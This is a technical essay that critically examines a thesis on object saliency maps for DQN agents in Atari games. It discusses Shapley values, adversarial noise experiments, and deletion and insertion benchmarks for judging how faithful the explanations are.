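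The opposite error occurs when two objects are valuable only in combination. A power pellet lets Ms. Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while. Suppose that moving left is worth 10 with a power pellet and a ghost nearby, but 6 if either or both are missing. Removing either object lowers the value by 4, so each scores 4. The scores sum to 8, but the two objects together add only 4 to the value.

Testing every pair of objects would catch both errors. A frame with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs, so this is practical for a few frames. But testing pairs would fail with three ghosts in the corridor, and there are 161,700 groups of three to test.

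### Shapley values

Game theory has a standard way to divide a result among players who depend on each other. The players join a game one by one, and each is credited with the change in the result when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. For n players it is

φ_i = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

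where C runs over all the groups that do not include player i, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the result the group achieves.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote, and no party can do so alone. When all three vote in favour, removing any one party doesn't change the result, so a one-at-a-time test would give each party zero, although each has a Shapley value of one third.

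For the two ghosts, let v be the value of left minus the value of right when only a given subset of the ghosts is in the frame. This margin is 1 with one or both ghosts and 10 − 14 = −4 with neither. The first ghost added raises the margin by 5, and the second adds nothing. Each ghost is added first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5. If v is instead the value of left, the power pellet and the ghost beside it have Shapley values of 2 each. In both cases, the Shapley values add up to the pair's full effect.

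Shapley values are the only way to divide a result among players while satisfying four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares. A player who never changes the result must get nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of their shares in the two games.

These conditions don't determine which result to divide. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that even a fair division of a Q-value can give a nonzero share to a feature that doesn't affect the choice of action. Its example is a small grid in which going north is best on every square. Going north is worth 8 from the lower two squares and 9 from the upper two, so without knowing its position the agent would expect 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower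 row reduces this to 8, and the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north whether or not it knows the coordinate.

In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcomes (the return the agent actually gets) and predictions (its estimate of that return). The object score belongs with predictions. The same feature can affect behaviour and predictions very differently, as in their example from Mastermind, a code-breaking game. On the first turn, the empty bottom row of the board shows that the game has just begun. This strongly raises the probability of the agent's guess but lowers the predicted return just as strongly, because early positions have poor prospects.

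A feature can change the agent's choice without changing how well the agent does. For example, a ghost could make the agent take one of two equally good corridors, which would change the action but not the result. Neither the object score nor the change in margin would reliably show whether a feature affects the result, since both come from the network's own estimates.

### What Shapley values cost

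An exact calculation needs the result for every possible group of features. Ten objects form 1,024 groups, 20 form about a million, and 100 form more than 10³⁰. The problem is still smaller for objects than for pixels, since a DQN's input has 28,224 numbers. To reduce the computation, Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features in vision tasks that have thousands of them, and an object is a natural group of pixels.

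The calculation can also use a random sample of orders. Each order of 100 objects takes about 100 passes through the network, so 1,000 orders take about 100,000 passes, compared with 101 for an ordinary object map.

Beechey and colleagues also avoid filling in the missing features, by averaging the output over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. This avoids impossible frames but requires estimating how often the agent visits each state. Exact calculation then takes computation proportional to 2ⁿ times the number of states. They describe a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit of exact calculation. None of their agents played Atari; they trained the Minesweeper agent with Q-learning and most of the others with value iteration, which computes the best policy directly.

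Averaging over real states can give credit to features that a network doesn't use. If a network ignores the score digits but responds to the number of pellets left, the digits still get some credit because they carry information about the pellets. Filling in the digits would correctly give them zero credit. Beechey and colleagues accept this drawback of averaging because they regard a policy's output for an impossible state as uninterpretable. For a claim about what drives a particular DQN, filling may be the less flawed method, provided that several kinds of fill give consistent results.

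To reduce the computation, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the Shapley values of all the features in any state, and another to estimate the results for incomplete groups of features. Once trained, the networks can explain many states without repeating the sampling. A flexible enough network with perfect training would in principle give the exact values, but in practice both networks make errors, and a user would be relying on two more neural networks to explain the first.

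Shapley values are also easy to misread. Removing ghost A alone doesn't change the margin, but its value of 2.5 might suggest that the margin would shift by that amount. The 2025 paper reports that the same group's 2023 paper accidentally swapped the values of the horizontal and vertical coordinates in a taxi game. The 2023 paper had given a plausible explanation for the swapped values.

A general claim about which features matter most would require averaging their Shapley values over a whole game, which is also not simple. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for action probabilities, every feature's average Shapley value over the states the agent visits is zero. The values measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, so the positive and negative ones cancel. A ranking of features would have to use absolute values or give some states more weight.

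### Tiny changes and large ones

The gradient map and the object map differ in the size of the change they measure and in whether they use pixels or objects.

Imagine fading an object into the filled frame, with t running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The object score is the total of the gradients along the way:

Q(s, a) − Q(s_O, a) = ∫₀¹ ∇Q(s_O + t(s − s_O), a) · (s − s_O) dt.

The gradient map uses only the gradient at t = 1. If the network were linear, the gradient would be the same at every t, and the object score would equal the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change in brightness. In a real DQN, the gradient can vary with t.

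For instance, a pellet might contribute min(x, 30)/10 to the Q-value, where x is its brightness. A network can build this function from two rectifiers. At a brightness of 100 the contribution is 3, and the gradient is zero because making the pellet slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the contribution. Removing the pellet, however, lowers the Q-value by 3.

The reverse can happen in an empty corridor, where a pixel may have a large gradient because brightening it would make it look a little like a pellet. The object map is blank at that spot because there is no object to remove. The bright spot on the gradient map is still correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the pixel.

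Pixel saliency is a linear approximation of the Q-value of one action, although Sundar describes it as a linear approximation of the "decision boundary". The boundary between going left and going right lies where their Q-values are equal, so studying it would require the gradient of the difference, Q(s, left) − Q(s, right). Computing that map takes only one backward pass, and any pixel that raises both values equally disappears from it. Pixel maps can therefore reflect the choice between actions as well as object maps can. If the usual object map does better than the usual pixel map in a test, the cause may be its use of whole objects or the larger change it makes to the frame, and the comparison can't separate the two.

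### Rainbow and the Value Prediction Network

Sundar uses object maps to compare two agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Rainbow and the Value Prediction Network (VPN). Rainbow is a DQN with several later improvements. The VPN learns to predict rewards and values in a simplified model of the game, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Rainbow's average score is almost double the VPN's. Sundar presents object maps and pixel maps of three frames for each agent, and argues that only the object maps give useful insight into why their performance differs.

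According to Sundar, Rainbow associates a high return with pellets close to Ms. Pac-Man and along her path, while all distant objects have equal influence "on the value of action taken". For the VPN, pellets in the direction of the move have a positive influence and those in the other direction a negative one, but distant objects "also impact the decision". Sundar thus describes an influence on value for Rainbow and on the decision for the VPN, although the score for both agents is the change in the Q-value of the chosen action.

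Distant objects could therefore change the VPN's estimates without changing its moves. If removing a distant pellet lowered the values of left, right and up from 10, 9 and 8 to 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5, the map would mark the pellet, but left would still have the highest value by the same margin. This wouldn't be a defect in the agent, because with γ = 0.99, a pellet eaten in 50 steps adds about 0.6 to an accurate Q-value.

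Sundar also says that the negative influence of pellets behind the VPN agent is "as expected". That would be true of a map of choice, because those pellets are a reason to turn back, but it is odd in a map of value. Ms. Pac-Man can return for a pellet behind her, so the pellet should normally add a little to the value of going left. It might lower that value if it delayed the next maze, since she has to clear all the pellets first. Otherwise, the negative score is probably due to an inaccurate estimate or an effect of the fill.

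The thesis presents the comparison as one of differences in value functions. The maps may well show such differences, though they cover only six frames and the thesis doesn't state whether both agents saw the same ones. The maps can't show that distant objects influence the VPN's decisions or that this influence explains its lower score. Calculating the change in margin for each object would test whether distant objects influence the decisions. Rainbow allows a further check because its design estimates V and A separately. Sundar describes this design but computes the maps from Q alone. Removing a distant pellet and recording which estimate changes would show whether the pellet affects Rainbow's estimate of the overall situation or the relative values of its actions.

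## Evidence from adversarial noise

Adversarial noise is a small change to a network's input, calculated to alter its output. Sundar uses it to argue that object pixels have the most impact on a DQN's decisions. In one Freeway frame, the agent chooses to move up, but after Sundar adds noise too faint for a person to notice, it chooses to move down. Sundar then lowers the permitted size of the noise on a Freeway frame and a Space Invaders frame, and observes that the remaining noise lies only on objects. The thesis treats this as proof of the claim, and as the reason for explaining the network's decisions object by object.

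### The fast gradient sign method

Sundar makes the noise with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first used on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to game-playing agents, including DQNs. The method needs a loss J that rises as the network's preference for its chosen action weakens. A tiny change to the frame usually leaves a DQN's action the same, so a loss based on the action alone would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into softmax shares. If â is the chosen action, the loss is

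J = −ln P(s, â),

and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇J = Σ over b ≠ â of P(s, b) · [∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, â)].

This gradient is zero for any pixel that raises every Q-value equally, so the noise targets the choice of action. In this respect, the experiment tests claims about decisions better than an object map does.

FGSM changes the whole input in a single step:

s_adv = s + ε · sign(∇J).

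Each pixel becomes brighter by ε if its gradient is positive and darker by ε if its gradient is negative. Changing one pixel has very little effect, but a DQN's input has 28,224 numbers, and all the changes push the loss in the same direction. Huang and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) on four Atari games. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. The DQNs tended to be the most vulnerable.

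### Why the noise might shrink onto objects

The sign formula applies when the limit is on the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm). Huang and colleagues also give versions for limits on the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Sundar prints the sign formula but lists all three norms as possible limits and doesn't say which one was used for the figures.

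The norm affects how the noise can be spread across the pixels. The example in this table is an input of three pixels whose gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02), with brightness measured in the 256 whole steps of an ordinary image file. The L2 and L1 limits follow Huang and colleagues' scaling, which sets each limit to the norm of a change of ε in every pixel. The L2 results are rounded to whole steps.

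| Limit | Noise at ε = 20 steps | Noise at ε = 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (20, −20, 20) | (2, −2, 2) |
| L2 | (34, −4, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| L1 | (60, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |

Under L∞, all three pixels change by the same amount, although the first has forty times the gradient of the third. Lowering ε makes the noise fainter but leaves it in the same places. Under L2, each change is proportional to the gradient, so as ε falls, the smaller changes round to zero and only the first pixel still shows noise. Under L1, the budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient until that pixel is fully black or white, then to the pixel with the next largest. In a full frame, a smaller L1 budget therefore changes fewer pixels.

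Sundar's observation fits L2 or L1, but not the sign formula printed in the thesis, unless something else removed the noise from the background.

A zero gradient could leave parts of a frame free of noise, since the sign of zero is zero. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found such noise-free patches in FGSM noise for a DQN playing Pong. Rectifiers can produce zero gradients because if every unit that responds to a patch of background is switched off, a tiny change to the patch has no effect on the output. But FGSM calculates the gradient on the original frame before scaling the noise by ε, so the same patches would be free of noise at every ε. Zero gradients can therefore explain noise that lies only on objects at every ε, but not noise that becomes confined to objects as ε falls.

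Under the L∞ limit, Huang and colleagues' ε of 0.001 changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of a brightness step. Rounding therefore removes the noise everywhere when the frame is saved as an ordinary image, even though the network responds to it. If a program cuts off the fraction instead of rounding, a pixel of brightness 90 that should fall to 89.75 becomes 89, while one that should rise to 90.25 stays at 90. A black pixel stays at 0 either way. In Space Invaders, where the background is black, the saved picture would then show noise only on objects, whatever the gradients were. This wouldn't explain the Freeway figure, because the road is grey.

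### What the figures would show

If the figures used the L2 norm, the noise is the rescaled gradient, and its faint parts disappear as ε shrinks. Each figure is then in effect a pixel saliency map of J with a threshold applied. Sundar criticises pixel saliency for capturing only local gradients, and the same limit applies to this evidence. The noise shows where a tiny change would most disturb the choice of action, which may not be where removing something would disturb it most.

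Noise on objects would mean that the individual pixels with the steepest gradients in those frames belong to objects, but not that objects matter more than the background in total. Suppose that 800 of the 28,224 input numbers lie on objects and have gradients of size 0.01, while the other 27,424 have gradients of size 0.001. L1 noise would fall on the objects first. But if every number changed by ε, the object pixels would raise the loss by 8ε and the background pixels by about 27ε.

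The thesis shows example frames from two games. It does not give the ε values, the number of frames, or the share of noise that lies on objects. Sundar also does not report whether the smallest noise, which is confined to objects, still changes the agent's action. If it doesn't, the frames show where the noise is but not that it affects a decision.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples undermines the inference from the location of the noise, because it shows that noise can work by adding an object where there was none. They applied L1 noise to a DQN playing Pong, and the best noise created a "fake" ball below the real one, which made the agent miss. The pixels that mattered most in that frame were empty background before the noise changed them. The example still supports the idea that balls matter to the network, since it was clearly sensitive to something that looked like one.

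### A fairer test

A fairer test would add noise to object and background regions of the same size and shape, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. For each frame, a program would copy an object's mask to an empty part of the screen to define the background region. It would then search for the noise within each region that reduces the action margin the most, and record how often the action changes. If object pixels matter more than background pixels, noise on the objects should change the action more often.

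For small changes, the gradient gives a quick estimate. The largest possible fall in the margin from noise in a region R is about

ε · Σ over i in R of |∂m/∂s_i|,

where m is the action margin and s_i is one input number. Comparing all the object pixels with the entire background would answer the separate question of which matters more in total.

The limit on pixel changes and the position of the background region could both distort the result. A large limit would let the program draw fake objects on the background, as in Pong, so the test should include small limits and report results for larger ones separately. The DQN's first-layer filters cover 8 × 8 pixels, so noise just beside a ghost is covered by some of the same filters as the ghost and may change its apparent shape. The copied masks should therefore lie at several distances from any object.

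The test would need many frames, but that isn't a serious obstacle. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), which Sundar cites, took 100 random observations from a DQN's memory and tried to make the network choose a different, randomly selected action in each. JSMA, a method that uses a saliency map to pick which pixels to change, succeeded every time. Counting how many of the changed pixels lay on objects would have taken little extra work.

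### Noise on a few pixels

Studies that change only a few pixels come closer to this test, because their attacks have to select which pixels to change. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed between one and ten pixels in six Atari games, using agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, all with the same network structure. A genetic algorithm, which didn't use gradients, searched for the positions and brightness changes that would maximise the softmax share of the best alternative action minus that of the original action. It stopped when the difference became positive, which means that the agent had switched actions.

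In Breakout, changing one pixel in each attacked frame cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. The attack skipped frames in which the agent had no strong preference. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN's score from 10,000 to 0. In another Breakout test, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 cut the DQN's score from 224 to 13.7.

A DQN's choice can depend on a single pixel, even in frames where it strongly prefers one action. Qu and colleagues show one Breakout frame in which changing a pixel switches the action from right to left, but they don't tally the positions of the effective pixels, so we can't tell whether those pixels tend to be on objects. Their algorithm has to output the positions, so a rerun could compare them with object masks. Because the algorithm stops at the first success, the pixels it finds would not necessarily be the most effective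 ones.

The search was faster when it started from the solution for the previously attacked frame, and sometimes that solution worked again unchanged. If effective pixels always lay on moving objects, an old position should often fail once the object had moved. But the objects may have moved only slightly, or the pixel may have been on something stationary, such as a brick, so this is weak, indirect evidence against the claim.

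Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, did map the sensitive positions, although by blacking out pixels instead of adding noise. The agents were double DQNs. For each pixel, Korkmaz set its brightness to zero, found the action a′ that the network now preferred, and calculated

K = Q(s, â) − Q(s, a′).

Both Q-values come from the original frame, so K is zero unless blacking out the pixel changes the action. K therefore measures the pixel's effect on the choice of action, weighted by how much lower the new action's Q-value is. Korkmaz summed these scores over many frames to make a map for each game.

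- In RoadRunner, the sensitive pixels formed several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't visit.
- In BankHeist, they lay on the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so the gauge carries useful information.
- In Freeway, they lay in the area where the agent plays.

The RoadRunner result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that objects matter most, at least if "objects" means things the agent can interact with. Whether the BankHeist result supports the claim depends on whether a gauge counts as an object. The Freeway result is consistent with the claim but doesn't separate the effect of the cars and the chicken from that of the road between them.

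Blacking out pixels also introduces a bias, because it does nothing to pixels that are already black. In a game with a black background, K would be zero across the background even if the network responded strongly to a bright dot there. Noise avoids this bias because it can change black pixels.

Korkmaz repeated the test on double DQNs trained to resist adversarial noise. In Freeway, the sensitive pixels now formed a regular grid instead of following the area of play. Which pixels a network is sensitive to therefore depends partly on how it was trained, so a few frames from one DQN can't establish a rule for all DQNs.

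### Whether object maps reveal the noise

Sundar also uses noise to show the advantage of object maps over pixel maps. The thesis compares both kinds of map for a Freeway frame and a Space Invaders frame, with and without noise. Sundar says that the object maps differ distinctly, and that the pixel maps also differ but are too hard to read for a person to tell that noise is present. Sundar suggests that an unaided person or a simple classifier could learn to detect noise from object maps, but doesn't test either.

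A visible difference between the clean and noisy maps isn't enough to detect noise, because someone looking for it would normally have only one map and would need to know how much object maps vary in ordinary play. The noise in these experiments is also meant to change the agent's action. When the action changes from up to down, the object map switches from Q(s, up) to Q(s, down) and may look quite different for that reason alone. Recalculating the clean map for "down" would show how much of the difference comes from the switch.

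The noise might also affect the segmentation that finds the objects. Suppose the noise makes a flat patch of 200 background pixels three brightness steps lighter than the larger flat region around it. Under Sundar's settings, the two merge only if they differ by less than 300/200 = 1.5 steps, so the patch stays separate and could appear on the map as an object. The strange shape would then be evidence of noise in the frame but reveal nothing about the network. A program could detect this noise more simply by checking whether areas that should be one flat colour still are.

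Different kinds of noise can affect a saliency map differently. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment, on a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. It covered parts of one frame, measured how the agents' responses changed, and calculated the share of saliency on the target. For the original Dreamer agent, the saliency stayed concentrated under some kinds of noise and moved towards the background under others. If a DQN's object maps behave similarly, a detector that looks for unusual maps would miss some noise.

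To confirm Sundar's observation, researchers would need to show people single maps from many frames, some clean and some noisy, and ask which frames are noisy. Object maps and pixel maps should come from the same frames. The set should include random noise of the same size, noise that does not change the action, and clean frames in which the agent makes a surprising move. The study should report the precision and recall of people's answers.

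Tekgul and colleagues report precision and recall for their own detector, which monitors an episode for unusual sequences of actions and uses no saliency map. Against FGSM noise on a DQN, its precision and recall were both 1.0 in Pong, 1.0 and 0.8 in Freeway, and 0.7 and 1.0 in Breakout. These scores are for whole episodes, so comparing them with object maps would require combining the judgements from many frames.

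## Evidence from deleting pixels in order of importance

A deletion test removes parts of a frame in the order a saliency map ranks them and records how quickly the network's output falls. If the map ranks the most influential parts first, the output should drop sharply in the first few steps. Sundar ran this test on a trained DQN to compare object saliency with four other methods, and object saliency did best. This is the only numerical comparison of saliency methods in Sundar's thesis.

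### How the test works

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, devised the test for image classifiers. The program ranks locations in the image by their saliency and replaces the 9 × 9 pixels around the top location with random values. It runs the network on the damaged image and records the output. Then it damages the second location as well, and so on for L steps. The score is the area over the perturbation curve,

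AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ from k = 0 to L of [ f(x₀) − f(x_k) ],

where x₀ is the original image, x_k is the image after k steps, and f is the output. The program then averages this over all the test images.

Sundar's f is the softmax share of the action that the DQN chose in the original frame. Suppose this share starts at 0.40 and falls to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 as the program damages three patches in turn. The drops from the original share are 0, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20, and the AOPC is their average, 0.48/4 = 0.12. If another map ranks the same patches in the opposite order, the share might fall from 0.40 to 0.38, 0.30 and 0.20. Its AOPC would be 0.08, although the final frame has the same damage.

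The AOPC doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently. An action with a share of 0.20 may still have the highest Q-value of the nine.

Samek and colleagues damaged 100 non-overlapping patches in each of 5,040 images per dataset, and repeated the process ten times with new random values. As a baseline, they also damaged patches in random order. On one of their three datasets, the gradient map did worse than random order. They attribute this partly to the photographs, which were unlike those used to train the network. Their second reason, which also applies to a DQN, is that a gradient describes a change in one direction, while the test is meant to find regions where almost any change lowers the output.

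*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally restates the test and specifies that the original map fixes the whole order of deletion. But the damage accumulates as pixels are deleted, so the test can detect objects that matter only in combination. The two ghosts that blocked the same corridor in the earlier example each score zero on an object map, so they are deleted late. The output then falls late in the test, and ranking the ghosts too low reduces the map's AOPC.

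### The thesis's comparison

Sundar averaged the AOPC over one episode of Ms. Pac-Man, leaving out the opening frames in which the agent does nothing. The patches were 9 × 9 pixels, as in the original test. The thesis presents the results as curves, without a table of numbers.

Object saliency had the highest AOPC, and its score kept rising as the program damaged more patches. The optimised mask had a comparable score in the first steps, which Sundar considers the most important. Sundar takes this as a sign that the mask method finds a minimal region that explains the decision.

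The gradient map and guided backpropagation did worse, with guided backpropagation slightly ahead. Both dipped below zero midway, which Sundar attributes mainly to the "highly local nature" of their explanations. Another possible cause is that the gradient map ignores the sign of the gradient. It may rank a ghost that lowers the chosen action's share as highly as a pellet that raises it. Erasing the ghost would then raise the share.

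Grad-CAM did worst and had some negative scores in the later steps. Sundar attributes this to the variety of frames in which a DQN chooses the same action, and adds that the DQN's training never matches images to labels. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably matters less here than elsewhere, because the test's patches are about as wide as the grid's cells.

It isn't clear what a score below zero means. The thesis describes the AOPC as a comparison with random order, but its formula doesn't include one. A negative score could mean that the chosen action's share rose above its starting value, or only that it fell less than it would have if patches were deleted in random order.

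This test measures the softmax share, which depends on the choice of action, whereas object saliency ranks objects by their effect on one Q-value. At the junction described earlier, object saliency would rank the pellet above the ghost, so the pellet would be deleted first, and the softmax share would not change. The other four methods explain the same Q-value, so they have the same problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a map based on the action margin would have done better than all five.

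### Problems with the design

The results come from one game and one episode. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an episode of several hundred frames provides far fewer than several hundred independent samples. The thesis gives no error bars, and a second episode might have changed the ranking of methods with similar scores.

The test also favours methods that work by removal. Object saliency and the optimised mask, which had the best results, both choose regions by removing parts of the image and measuring the effect, as the test does. The advantage is limited because object saliency fills a mask with background, while the test fills a patch with noise. Including blur perturbation would have helped to show whether the high score was due to objects or whether any removal method would have done well.

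*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes a related test, the single-deletion protocol, which deletes one feature at a time and compares the change in output with the feature's saliency score. If this test used the same fill and output as object saliency, it would be circular. Object saliency would get a perfect result because its scores are those changes in output.

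Patches of 9 × 9 pixels are large for an Atari frame. Each patch covered 0.157% of the image in Samek and colleagues' photographs, but it covers 1.1% of the 84 × 84 frame that a DQN receives, about seven times as much. The thesis doesn't give the resolution, but even on the console's full-size screen a patch would cover 0.24%. A pellet may take up only four pixels of the network's input, so a patch centred a few pixels away still erases it, perhaps along with the next pellet and some wall. A map that outlines the pellet exactly therefore scores no higher than one with a blurry spot nearby, and the test hides much of the difference between an object map and a pixel map.

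A patch of noise also adds new content to the image while deleting the old. In an empty corridor, the network might respond to the random bright pixels as if they were pellets or part of a ghost.

Overlapping patches could distort the comparison further. Samek and colleagues' patches didn't overlap, but Sundar describes damaging the area around each pixel in turn and doesn't mention preventing overlap. All the pixels of an object have the same score on an object map, so the first 64 steps might fall on one object of 8 × 8 pixels and damage an area of only 16 × 16, or 256 pixels. On a gradient map with scattered bright spots, 64 separate patches would cover 5,184 pixels, nearly three-quarters of the network's input. If this happened, the amount of damage at the same step would differ greatly between the curves. Object saliency's lead would be more impressive in one way, since it had a larger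 effect with less damage, but the gradient maps' poor scores might only reflect frames full of noise.

Deleting one whole object at each step would address the problem of patch size. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) adapts the AOPC in this way for an image classifier, treating each image segment as one region. Deleting a large object would still lower the output more than deleting a small one, so a fair plot would show the drop in output against the area removed.

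The unfamiliarity of the damaged frames is harder to deal with. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* describes a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the model on damaged images after each level of deletion. For a DQN, this would mean training a new agent at every level, and the new agents might rely on different parts of the frame than the agent Sundar wanted to explain.

Even if these problems were fixed, the comparison would be only indirect evidence that objects matter most, since it ranks saliency methods and does not compare objects with background. The random baseline doesn't provide that comparison either, because pellets are spread over most of the maze and a random patch will often contain one.

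### Randomising the network

A map might do well in a deletion test by picking out features of the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. Any program that marks small bright shapes on a dark background will find pellets and ghosts. Parameter-randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The check replaces the output layer's weights with random ones and redraws the map, then continues layer by layer back to the first. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't explain what the network learned.

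Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran these checks on DQNs that played Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods, all of which alter the frame and measure the effect:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a small square of one colour across the frame and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
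- Blur perturbation is the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which Huber and colleagues call noise sensitivity.
- SARFA is Puri and colleagues' score, applied here to small black circles.
- RISE covers the frame with many random soft masks, and scores a pixel by the average Q-value of the masked frames, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.
- LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out many random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the superpixels left visible. Each superpixel's weight in the model is its score.

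Huber and colleagues measured similarity between maps by the rank order of the pixels' scores, local structure, and the pattern of edges. Most of the maps changed a lot when the weights changed. Blur perturbation was an exception, because its maps depended little on the output layer, which affects the decision most directly. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the change across all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

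LIME passed the tests of rank order and local structure, but the edges in its saliency maps stayed much the same when the network changed. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME's superpixels come from the frame, so their borders don't depend on the network.

Neither they nor Sundar tested object saliency in this way. Object saliency uses the chosen action's Q-value, so it probably avoids the problem with blur perturbation. But its outlines, like LIME's, come from the frame, so an object map of a DQN with random weights would still show clean ghosts and pellets, only in different shades. These shapes make an object map look convincing, but they are not evidence that it is right. A reader would have to judge the map by its shades.

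Passing the check is only weak evidence that a method works well. Huber and colleagues say these checks identify methods that don't work at all, but don't measure how well the others work.

### Revealing pixels instead of deleting them

For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues used insertion instead of deletion, which they felt was too similar to how the maps were made. Insertion starts with a completely covered frame and reveals 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in order from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The area under the curve is larger when the output rises faster.

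They ran each test with two outputs. One was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its original value, which mostly reflects the value of the state. The other was an estimate of the action's advantage, its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the actions. At the junction, left has an estimated advantage of 10 − 9 = 1. Removing the pellet leaves it at 1, and removing the ghost cuts it to 0.33, so this output shows which object affects the choice.

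They also used two covers, black and random noise. Black resembles the background in most Atari games, so covering something in black comes close to deleting it. These are the mean areas with a black cover:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME (Felzenszwalb) | LIME (Quickshift) | LIME (SLIC) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
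| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 5.80 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 5.12 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
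| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores vary a lot between states. Occlusion's score of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the LIME scores for Breakout's Q-value have standard deviations of about 9 or 10.

Some of the Q-value scores are oddly high. Each curve ends at 1, when the whole frame is visible. If the horizontal axis also runs from 0 to 1, as the random-order scores of about 0.5 in three of the games suggest, then an area of 5.65 means that partly covered frames had Q-values several times higher than the complete frame. A frame that shows the pellets while the ghosts are still covered might well have such a high Q-value. The test would then give a high score to a map that finds whatever inflates the Q-value, even if it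 doesn't fully explain the original estimate.

The results with a noise cover were much worse. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, revealing pixels in random order gave a higher advantage score than any of the original maps. For Q-values, RISE did best in three of the four games, but it barely beat random order in two of them.

Huber and colleagues then changed the colour occlusion used from black to grey. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion's Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with the noise cover but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 with the black cover, which was below random order. When they replaced SARFA's black circles with blur, its advantage score showed the same pattern, rising from −0.74 to 1.12 with noise and falling from 1.70 to 0.23 with black. Insertion therefore didn't remove the circularity they were worried about, because maps still did best when the test covered the frame in a similar way to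 the saliency method.

This makes Sundar's result somewhat harder to dismiss. Object saliency fills its masks with background, much like occlusion with black, yet it did well in a test that used random noise. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because deleting a few patches leaves most of the frame intact, while insertion starts from pure noise.

Huber and colleagues conclude that two factors should guide the choice of method. The first is whether the user wants to explain the value of the state or the choice of action. Occlusion and RISE suited explaining state value, and SARFA suited explaining the choice of action. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps they examined, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while every other method often did. The score is a good indication of how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move. The second factor is which kind of change to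 the frame is meaningful for the user's question. Black occlusion tests which things matter by their presence. Object saliency tests much the same thing, so by these results it should explain state value better than the choice of action.

### Whether regions beat finer patches

LIME is the closest method in the benchmark to object saliency, which Huber and colleagues didn't include. One of its three versions even uses Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's segmentation, as Sundar did. The final settings were:

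| Segmentation | Settings | Random combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | scale 21, smoothing width 0.5, minimum size 4 pixels | 1,000 |
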